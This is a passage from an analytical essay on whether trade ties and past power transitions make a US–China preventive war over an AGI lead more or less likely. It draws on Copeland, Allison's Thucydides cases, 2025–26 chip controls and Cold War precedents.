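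Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, reply that the First World War began where economic ties were weak. The highly integrated powers of western Europe had come through a series of crises without war, including two over Morocco. In eastern Europe, where ties were weaker, crises regularly turned violent, and the one between Austria-Hungary and Serbia led to the war. Germany and Russia had strengthened their commitments to these allies, which let the states with the least to lose economically make decisions for everyone else.

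If this is right, 1914 is a poor precedent for a direct attack by the United States or China on the other's AI programme, because such a war would begin between two closely connected economies. It is a better precedent for a war that begins with a crisis involving an ally. North Korea has a defence treaty with China and little trade with anyone else, so a crisis it started could draw in both powers in much the same way.

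The reply does not show that trade would have stopped a government that felt its survival was at stake. Commercial ties did not keep Britain, France or Germany out of the First World War once it began. Engelsberg Ideas' *Did globalisation cause the First World War?* takes a further warning from William Mulligan's book on the war's economic origins, that trade and financial links can themselves cause tension.

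### Ties that leaders expect to lose

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland argues that whether trade restrains a state depends on the trade its leaders expect in future. Leaders who expect trade to continue have a reason to keep the peace, but if they expect a partner to cut it off, their dependence on that trade gives them a reason to fight before their state grows weaker.

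Japan in 1941 is the standard example. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which stopped the supply that summer. Japan's leaders saw their country losing its position as a great power and attacked Pearl Harbor in December, although many of them thought they would probably lose the war.

Suppose lost trade accounts for 3 of the 5 units in *C* in the first section's inequality. If leaders expect to lose that trade even without a war, war no longer adds those 3 units to their losses, and its expected loss falls from 15 units to 12, which equals the expected benefit. If the embargo also slowed the state's own AI programme, raising the rival's chance of dominance from 30 to 35 per cent, the expected benefit would rise to 14 units and war would look worthwhile.

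Copeland studied 40 crises and wars involving great powers between 1790 and 1991, and reports that about 87 per cent of cases support the theory. McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016) praise parts of the book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, but raise several objections. Benjamin Fordham, the most critical reviewer, points out that Copeland looks only at crises, wars and the periods leading up to them. This leaves out countries that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after 1896, so the method cannot show how often trade prevented a crisis. Fordham also thinks Copeland dismisses domestic politics too easily, since assassinations in Japan had helped put uncompromising men in charge before anyone discussed attacking Pearl Harbor.

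Gartzke adds that the argument about lost income was always about future income, since a government cannot lose trade that has already happened. If so, Copeland's theory is less original than it looks, but it still implies that when both governments expect trade to end, a record year for trade is weak evidence that either will avoid war.

A related theory fits AI even more closely. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) argue that a stronger state may try to hold back a weaker state's economic growth because it fears for its own security, and that the weaker state may then prefer war even if it is still rising. They apply this theory to the Second World War, but a Chinese leader might describe American chip controls in similar terms.

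### Chip controls and the trade truce

Both countries tightened their controls in 2025, relaxed some of them after a truce, and were arguing over new American rules by late 2026.

| Date | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | Widens controls on chips | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs on Chinese goods, to a total of 145% | Raises tariffs to 125% and restricts rare earths |
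| September–October 2025 | Extends export controls to affiliates of listed companies, then announces an extra 100% tariff | Widens its rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | Suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Suspends the minerals ban and the wider rare-earth controls |
| January 2026 | Begins case-by-case review of H200 chip sales to China | |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad | Extends both suspensions to January 2027 |

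The trade war of 2025 is a fair example of signalling. Reuters' *How Trump and Xi went from tariff war to trade truce* (2026) describes how each side answered the other's tariffs within days, until talks in Geneva in May cut the American rate to 30 per cent and the Chinese rate to 10. China widened its rare-earth controls in October, and Presidents Trump and Xi reached a truce later that month. Each government had learned what the other could tolerate, and neither had used force. But a decisive lead in AGI would be hard to divide or restore, unlike the tariffs and market access they were bargaining over.

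The United States then relaxed its chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number sold in the United States, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. The US government would also receive 25 per cent of the revenue. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said China was "rejecting" the chip.

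In November 2026 the Commerce Department again tightened its rules on selling AI chips abroad. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that exporters and data centres must check whether their customers are owned or controlled from China or another embargoed country. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, because American officials think buyers there are more likely to pass them on. The rule followed a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

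If Washington enforces the rule strictly, China could lose much of the computing power it had expected to rent or smuggle, which made up nearly two fifths of its forecast total. American leaders would then have less reason to attack, because they would worry less about a Chinese breakthrough. Chinese leaders would have more reason to attack, because they would see a higher chance of American dominance and have less future trade to protect. The H200 licences had the opposite effect on each government.

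Both governments have nevertheless been careful. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). China called the new rule a breach of the truce, but a week later it extended its suspension of the minerals ban, and one of its airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. Xi also wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Economic ties seem to restrain both sides, at least from measures far milder than war.

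The domestic politics are more mixed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is among the strongest American supporters of selling chips to China, and after Huang resigned in November, Trump pressed the company to reinstate him. Yet the Megaspeed affair strengthened the position of members of Congress who want tighter controls. One bill would push the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies have much less freedom to lobby publicly against their government.

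The truce also gives neither side much reason to plan for the long term. The first suspensions lasted a year, but the extensions in autumn 2026 added only about two months. ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped to use the time to explore a bigger deal, and that the two governments were discussing a channel for serious AI incidents. In Copeland's theory, how long such a deal lasted would matter more than how much trade it covered.

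The effect of self-sufficiency is harder to judge. China's chip exports rose 137 per cent by value in the year to October 2026, though that includes many ordinary chips and may partly reflect higher prices. The Pentagon became the largest shareholder in an American rare-earth producer in 2025. As each country replaces the other's supplies, it will have less to lose from war. But a China that could make its own advanced chips would also have less to fear from American export controls and more hope of catching up without war. For the country that is behind, the second effect could easily be larger.

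### If leaders think sovereignty is at stake

Economic ties matter most when the case for attacking is already weak. With the first section's figures, war brings an expected loss of 15 units and a benefit of 12. Without the 5 units of direct and economic cost (*C*), the loss would be only 10 and leaders would attack. But if leaders thought domination as bad as nuclear war, the benefit would rise to 24 units, and *C* would have to exceed 14 to deter them. No plausible growth in trade would raise it that far, so deterrence would have to come mostly from nuclear weapons.

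Trade is therefore only a minor restraint on a government that fears for its sovereignty. It is more useful before that fear takes hold, when it gives leaders a reason to negotiate and businesses a reason to push for negotiation. It could also help keep a limited dispute over chips from turning into a general confrontation in which AGI looked like a matter of survival.

Trade could fall somewhat without this restraint failing, since companies look for new suppliers for many reasons. It would be more worrying if China let the suspensions lapse and cut off rare earths while moving its reserves out of dollars and stockpiling far more oil and food than its economy needed. It would also be worrying if Washington paid for expensive substitutes across whole industries and stopped offering to relax its chip controls in exchange for concessions. The clearest sign would be a greater willingness among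 leaders to bear economic pain. In 2025 both governments backed away from tariffs above 100 per cent within about a month. If they kept such measures in place for a year despite falling incomes and business protests, they would probably have decided that something mattered more to them than trade.

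## What past shifts in power between states show

Trade did not keep Britain and Germany at peace in 1914, and some scholars see their war as part of a much older pattern in which rising states end up fighting established ones. They call the period when a rising state approaches or overtakes the leading one a power transition. If most power transitions ended in war, war between the United States and China would seem more likely. But not every such war is preventive, so it matters who started each one and why.

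### Power transition theory

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in 1958. In his account, the leading state builds an international order that benefits itself and its allies. War becomes likely when a challenger that dislikes this order grows almost as strong as the leader. Researchers in this tradition usually put the danger point at 80 per cent of the leader's power.

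Organski expected the challenger to start the war before it had caught up. He and Jacek Kugler later concluded that challengers attacked only after overtaking the leader. In DiCicco, Chong and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-2* (2020), the reviewers of a book by Steve Chan still disagree about the theory. One of them, Jack Levy, points out that a challenger that attacks early will probably lose, so it should wait. The declining state can foresee this, which gives it a reason to attack first. Levy treats these as two separate routes to war, and only the second, an attack by the declining state, is preventive.

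Some defenders of the theory doubt that leading states would start preventive wars. Ronald Tammen and colleagues argued in 2000 that such a war would break the leading state's own rules and might split its alliances. Levy is not persuaded that these would be leaders' main concerns, and suspects that the material losses from fighting a nuclear power would matter far more. Patrick Rhamey, another reviewer, cites a 2003 study by Douglas Lemke as evidence that leading states are less likely to start a war than challengers that have already overtaken them.

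### Allison's sixteen cases

Graham Allison popularised the term "Thucydides trap" for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, compiled by Allison's project at Harvard's Belfer Center, lists sixteen such rivalries since the late fifteenth century and counts twelve that ended in war.

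The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains that the researchers looked for these rivalries in standard histories and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. Only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 met their criteria, so by this count, most wars did not involve a change of leading power.

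The table shows who moved first in the twelve rivalries that led to war, based mainly on the case file's own summaries.

| War | Ruling power | Rising power | Who moved first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habsburg–Valois wars, from 1521 | France | Habsburgs | France |
| Ottoman–Habsburg wars, from 1526 | Habsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Ottoman Empire |
| Thirty Years' War, from 1630 | Habsburgs | Sweden | Sweden |
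| Anglo-Dutch wars, from 1652 | Dutch Republic | England | England |
| Anglo-French wars, 1689–1763 | France | Britain | Varied from war to war |
| French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars | Britain | France | France, in 1792–93 |
| Crimean War, 1853–56 | Britain and France | Russia | Britain and France, after Russia and the Ottomans were already fighting |
| Franco-Prussian War, 1870–71 | France | Prussia | France, after Prussia provoked it |
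| Wars of 1894 and 1904 | China and Russia | Japan | Japan |
| First World War | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | Germany |
| Second World War in Europe | Britain, France and the Soviet Union | Germany | Germany |
| Pacific War, from 1941 | United States | Japan | Japan |

The rising power moved first in eight of the twelve cases, and the ruling power in three at most. France's declaration of war on Prussia in 1870 is the clearest example of a ruling power attacking to stop a rival's growth. But the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck deliberately provoked the war, and France's defeat completed the shift in power that France had feared.

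This count misses some preventive motives, because a state can be rising against one rival and declining against another. Japan was a rising power in 1904, but it attacked before Russia could finish strengthening its forces in the Far East. Germany was overtaking Britain in 1914, but its generals feared Russia, whose army they expected to be three times the size of theirs by 1917. Japan's leaders in 1941 thought an American oil embargo would ruin them. Adding these three cases raises the number with a strong preventive motive from three to six, out of sixteen.

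### Disputes over the cases

Levy thinks Allison misreads the First World War as a struggle between Britain and Germany. Their naval race was largely over by 1912, and Germany saw Russia as its main threat. If Levy is right, the war is a weak example of a challenger fighting the leading power.

Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, objects more generally to the choice of cases. Hanania argues that Allison does not define terms such as "rise" or "rapid shift" precisely enough for anyone to check the list, and that a list of rivalries leaves out rising states that never became rivals. Hanania compares the method to picking the most aggressive people in a bar and counting how many end up fighting. Allison answers that he tried to include every case, not a sample, so the usual problem of selection bias does not arise. This does not answer the second objection, because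 a complete list of rivalries still leaves out the states that avoided rivalry.

Adding cases also weakens Allison's finding that twelve of sixteen cases ended in war. If the true chance of war were 50 per cent, twelve or more wars in sixteen cases would occur about 4 per cent of the time. Hanania notes that Allison's project was considering fourteen more cases, of which seven ended in war. Including them would make nineteen wars in thirty cases, and at the same 50 per cent chance, at least that many would occur about 10 per cent of the time. Among the cases since 1950, only one in seven led to war.

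Allison agrees that his cases are too few to support a statistical law and says he never meant to "create a data set for statisticians". But as Hanania points out, Allison also wrote in *The Atlantic* that, judging by the historical record, war between the United States and China was more likely than not. Cases too few to support a statistical law cannot support that claim either.

Some critics also dispute Allison's reading of Thucydides. In *There is no Thucydides Trap* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2017), the historian Arthur Waldron says the classicists Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian proved long ago that the Greek text contains no such trap. Waldron considers Allison's book superficial, and McKinney (2017), in *Straw Men and the Thucydides Trap*, considers Waldron's review equally superficial. The dispute has little bearing on AGI, because a misreading of Thucydides would not change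 who attacked whom in the later cases.

Another objection is that states go to war over particular disputes. *Destined for War* (Freedman, 2017), a review of Allison's book, lists places that could draw the United States and China into a fight, including Taiwan, the Philippines and Korea. Whether they fight will depend on how hard China presses its claims and on what others do, for example whether Taiwan formally declares independence. A change in the balance of power might still make either government less willing to compromise.

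### Larger statistical studies

Power transition researchers have tried to make up for the shortage of cases by studying states of every size. Rhamey says these studies consistently find that war is more likely between states of roughly equal power, and more likely still if one of them is dissatisfied. However, dissatisfaction is hard to measure. Researchers have used the similarity of two states' alliances, or the interest rate a government pays on its debt, but Levy reports that none of these measures is generally accepted.

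Rough equality in power could also raise the risk of war and still leave it low. If it tripled a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, for example, the risk would be 0.3 per cent.

Equal power also does not indicate which state will attack. Bell and Johnson's study found that states expected to grow stronger were more likely to be attacked, which is more direct evidence of a preventive motive. The study covers many pairs of states in which neither could destroy the other.

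### Britain and the United States around 1900

The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s. In 1895 the two countries came close to war over Venezuela's border with a British colony, and the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, warned that a war with America had become "something more than a possibility". Britain then gave way on one issue after another, including the Alaskan border and control of the future Panama Canal. By 1904 the head of the Royal Navy thought preparing for war with the United States was pointless because Britain was sure to lose.

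In *How International Hegemony Changes Hands* (2018), an essay for Cato Unbound, the foreign policy scholar Kori Schake argues that Britain and the United States stayed at peace because they saw themselves as alike. Britain was becoming more democratic and the United States was acquiring an empire, so each came to resemble the other more than any other power. Many Britons thought a war with America would be fratricide. In a reply on the same site, *The Future of U.S.-China Relations Begins at Home* (2018), Allison gives more weight to the threat from Germany and Russia, which were closer to Britain and more dangerous. Britain also could not easily have defended Canada. Power transition theorists add that the United States was broadly content with the British-led order and wanted only a larger share of its benefits.

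Most of these conditions are missing today. Schake thinks the United States and China see little similarity between themselves, and no third power threatens the United States enough to make it seek China's friendship. Chan thinks China is mostly satisfied with the present order, but Schake thinks its leaders believe the time has come to challenge it.

Britain also had less to lose than a state that fears a rival's superintelligence. It gave up its leading position in the Americas, but the United States did not threaten to take over Britain. In 1902 Salisbury regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could have kept the United States to a manageable size, and said that "two such chances are not given to a nation". By the time his government saw the danger, it was too late to attack, and accommodation was much the better choice.

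Schake told the maritime security group CIMSEC, in the interview *Bow to the Hegemon*, that the shift from British to American dominance is the only true case of a peaceful transition. She thinks Allison stretched the definition to find others, such as Germany's rise in Europe after 1990. Britain, France and Germany all relied on the United States for their security, so a stronger Germany gave the other two little reason to fear an attack.

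### Japan's economic rise after 1945

Allison's sixteen cases leave out Japan's recovery from the Second World War, although Japan had the world's second-largest economy by the end of the 1960s. By the 1980s its companies led the world in memory chips, and many Americans feared that Japan would overtake the United States. In response, the US government pressed Japan to limit car exports, negotiated an agreement on semiconductors in 1986, and put 100 per cent tariffs on some Japanese electronics the next year, but no one in power seriously considered using force.

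Japan was an American ally with American troops on its soil. It had no nuclear weapons and spent only about 1 per cent of its income on defence. Its economic growth therefore didn't become a military threat, and the United States could expect to keep its influence over Japanese policy. Hanania observes that if China had risen in the same way, without becoming more militarily assertive, Allison's definition would not have counted it as a case.

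China meets none of these conditions. It has its own nuclear forces, claims territory that the United States helps to defend, and is building a military to match its economy. Japan's rise does show that the United States can lose its lead in an important technology without seeing this as a reason for war. But some people think AGI could threaten American independence, which memory chips could not have done.

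### The Soviet decline of the 1980s

The Soviet Union in the early 1980s is the most useful precedent, because it was a nuclear power losing ground to a hostile rival. Its economy had almost stopped growing, and it was falling behind in computing and electronics. In 1984 the chief of its general staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, warned publicly that new guided weapons were becoming almost as destructive as nuclear ones. Soviet leaders were frightened too, and in 1981 their intelligence services began a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a nuclear attack.

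The closest parallel with AGI is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that President Reagan announced in 1983. If it had worked, it might have left the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. Soviet leaders studied cheap ways to defeat it instead of attacking before it was ready, and Mikhail Gorbachev tried to negotiate limits on it. A summit in 1986 failed because Reagan refused to confine the project to the laboratory, but the following year the two leaders signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. The Soviet Union then gave up Eastern Europe and collapsed in 1991 without attacking the United States.

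The Belfer Center says most historians think fear of nuclear destruction kept the superpowers from going to war, while others stress distance, better reconnaissance or the habits of cooperation that grew out of arms control. Two other reasons probably mattered in the 1980s: nuclear weapons protected the Soviet Union from conquest however badly its economy performed, and war could not have reversed the country's decline, which came mainly from the Soviet system itself. Gorbachev thought reform might reverse it, though a different leader might have been less willing to concede so much.

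The first of these reasons applies to China, but less strongly, because China has several hundred nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union had around 40,000 in 1986. The second also applies if American power comes mainly from wide use of AI across the economy, as Jeffrey Ding's theory implies. If the American lead depended on a few data centres, an attack might look like a way to end it.

Soviet leaders also had time, because the missile shield would have taken many years to build and its technical problems became clear long before anyone could deploy it. China's leaders might have only months to judge an AI system they could not inspect.

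### Powers whose growth slows

Michael Beckley, a political scientist, argues that a rising power is most dangerous when its growth slows. He and Levy both say that a state still gaining strength does better to wait. But if its economy falters and its rivals unite against it, its leaders may decide to take what they can before their position gets worse. Beckley and Hal Brands made this case in 2021, citing Japan's attacks in 1904 and 1941 and Germany's decision for war in 1914. They think China is now slowing and meeting growing resistance abroad.

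If they are right, the same American breakthrough would alarm a stagnant China more than one that expected to catch up. But two of the clearest slowdowns since 1945 did not lead to a war between great powers. The Soviet Union retreated in the late 1980s, and Japan stayed peaceful after its boom ended in the early 1990s. Beckley and Brands also count American expansion in the late nineteenth century as an example of their pattern, but the United States then fought Spain, a much weaker power, and avoided war with Britain. On that evidence, a stagnating China would be more likely to pressure a weaker neighbour than to bomb American data centres, although a war over Taiwan could draw in the United States.

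It is also unclear whether China's leaders think their country has peaked. Doshi (2026) argues in *When Xi Comes to Washington* that China established itself as a true peer of the United States in 2025, when its controls on rare earths led the United States to reduce tariffs. On a visit to Washington in September 2026, President Xi said that "the Thucydides Trap can be overcome" (Wang 2026, *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*). Leaders say such things for diplomatic reasons, but a government that expects its position to improve has less reason to risk war. Chan worries that constant talk of the trap could do harm by leading each country to see the other as a future enemy.

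### How far the comparison carries over to AGI

Most of the power shifts on Allison's list took decades. Britain had about thirty years between losing its economic lead and accepting American dominance in the western hemisphere, and it used the later years to settle disputes one by one and find allies elsewhere. An AI-driven shift might give a government only a year or two to adjust.

In three of Allison's cases, power shifted much faster than in the rest, and the results were very different. After Columbus reached the Americas in 1492, Spain's position improved very quickly, and Portugal threatened war. Both countries were short of money, and their kings feared excommunication if they defied the pope, so in 1494 they divided the new lands by treaty. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, and France went to war with Prussia four years later. Germany produced 368 military aircraft in 1933 and 5,235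 in 1938. Britain and France missed the best time to stop it, partly because they misjudged what Hitler wanted.

A fast shift can therefore lead to a bargain, a preventive war or a failure to act. A bargain over AGI would be harder than the one in 1494, because Spain and Portugal could split territory, but nobody knows how to split a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help in ways unavailable to earlier rivals, by making arms agreements easier to monitor and perhaps even letting governments make binding commitments. That would address the commitment problem, but it would do little good if the leading state had to reach AGI first and its rival was unwilling to wait.

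Past losers could also hope to recover. France rebuilt its army after 1871 and found an ally in Russia, and Germany became a great power again within twenty years of its defeat in 1918. If an AGI lead were permanent, a government that waited would risk far more than these states did, and the temptation to attack would be stronger than history suggests. But most of the wars in Allison's list took place before nuclear weapons existed, so if those weapons still protected the loser, the temptation would be weaker than the list suggests.

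The cases since 1950 are more relevant for that reason, but they are few. Even if the risk of war had been 50 per cent each time, there would have been a 6 per cent chance of at most one war in seven cases. Several of the states involved were also allies, and no nuclear power in these cases believed it was months away from losing its ability to retaliate.

The record still gives a rough starting estimate. One in seven of the recent transitions led to war, and in Allison's list the ruling power moved first in three of the twelve rivalries that ended in war. Multiplying these fractions puts the chance of a war started by the declining power at about 3.6 per cent over a whole transition. Counting all six cases with a strong preventive motive doubles this to about 7 per cent. Both figures combine small samples from different periods, and neither allows for the speed of an AI race. A reader should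 start higher if they expect AGI to bring permanent domination, and lower if they expect nuclear deterrence to survive AGI.
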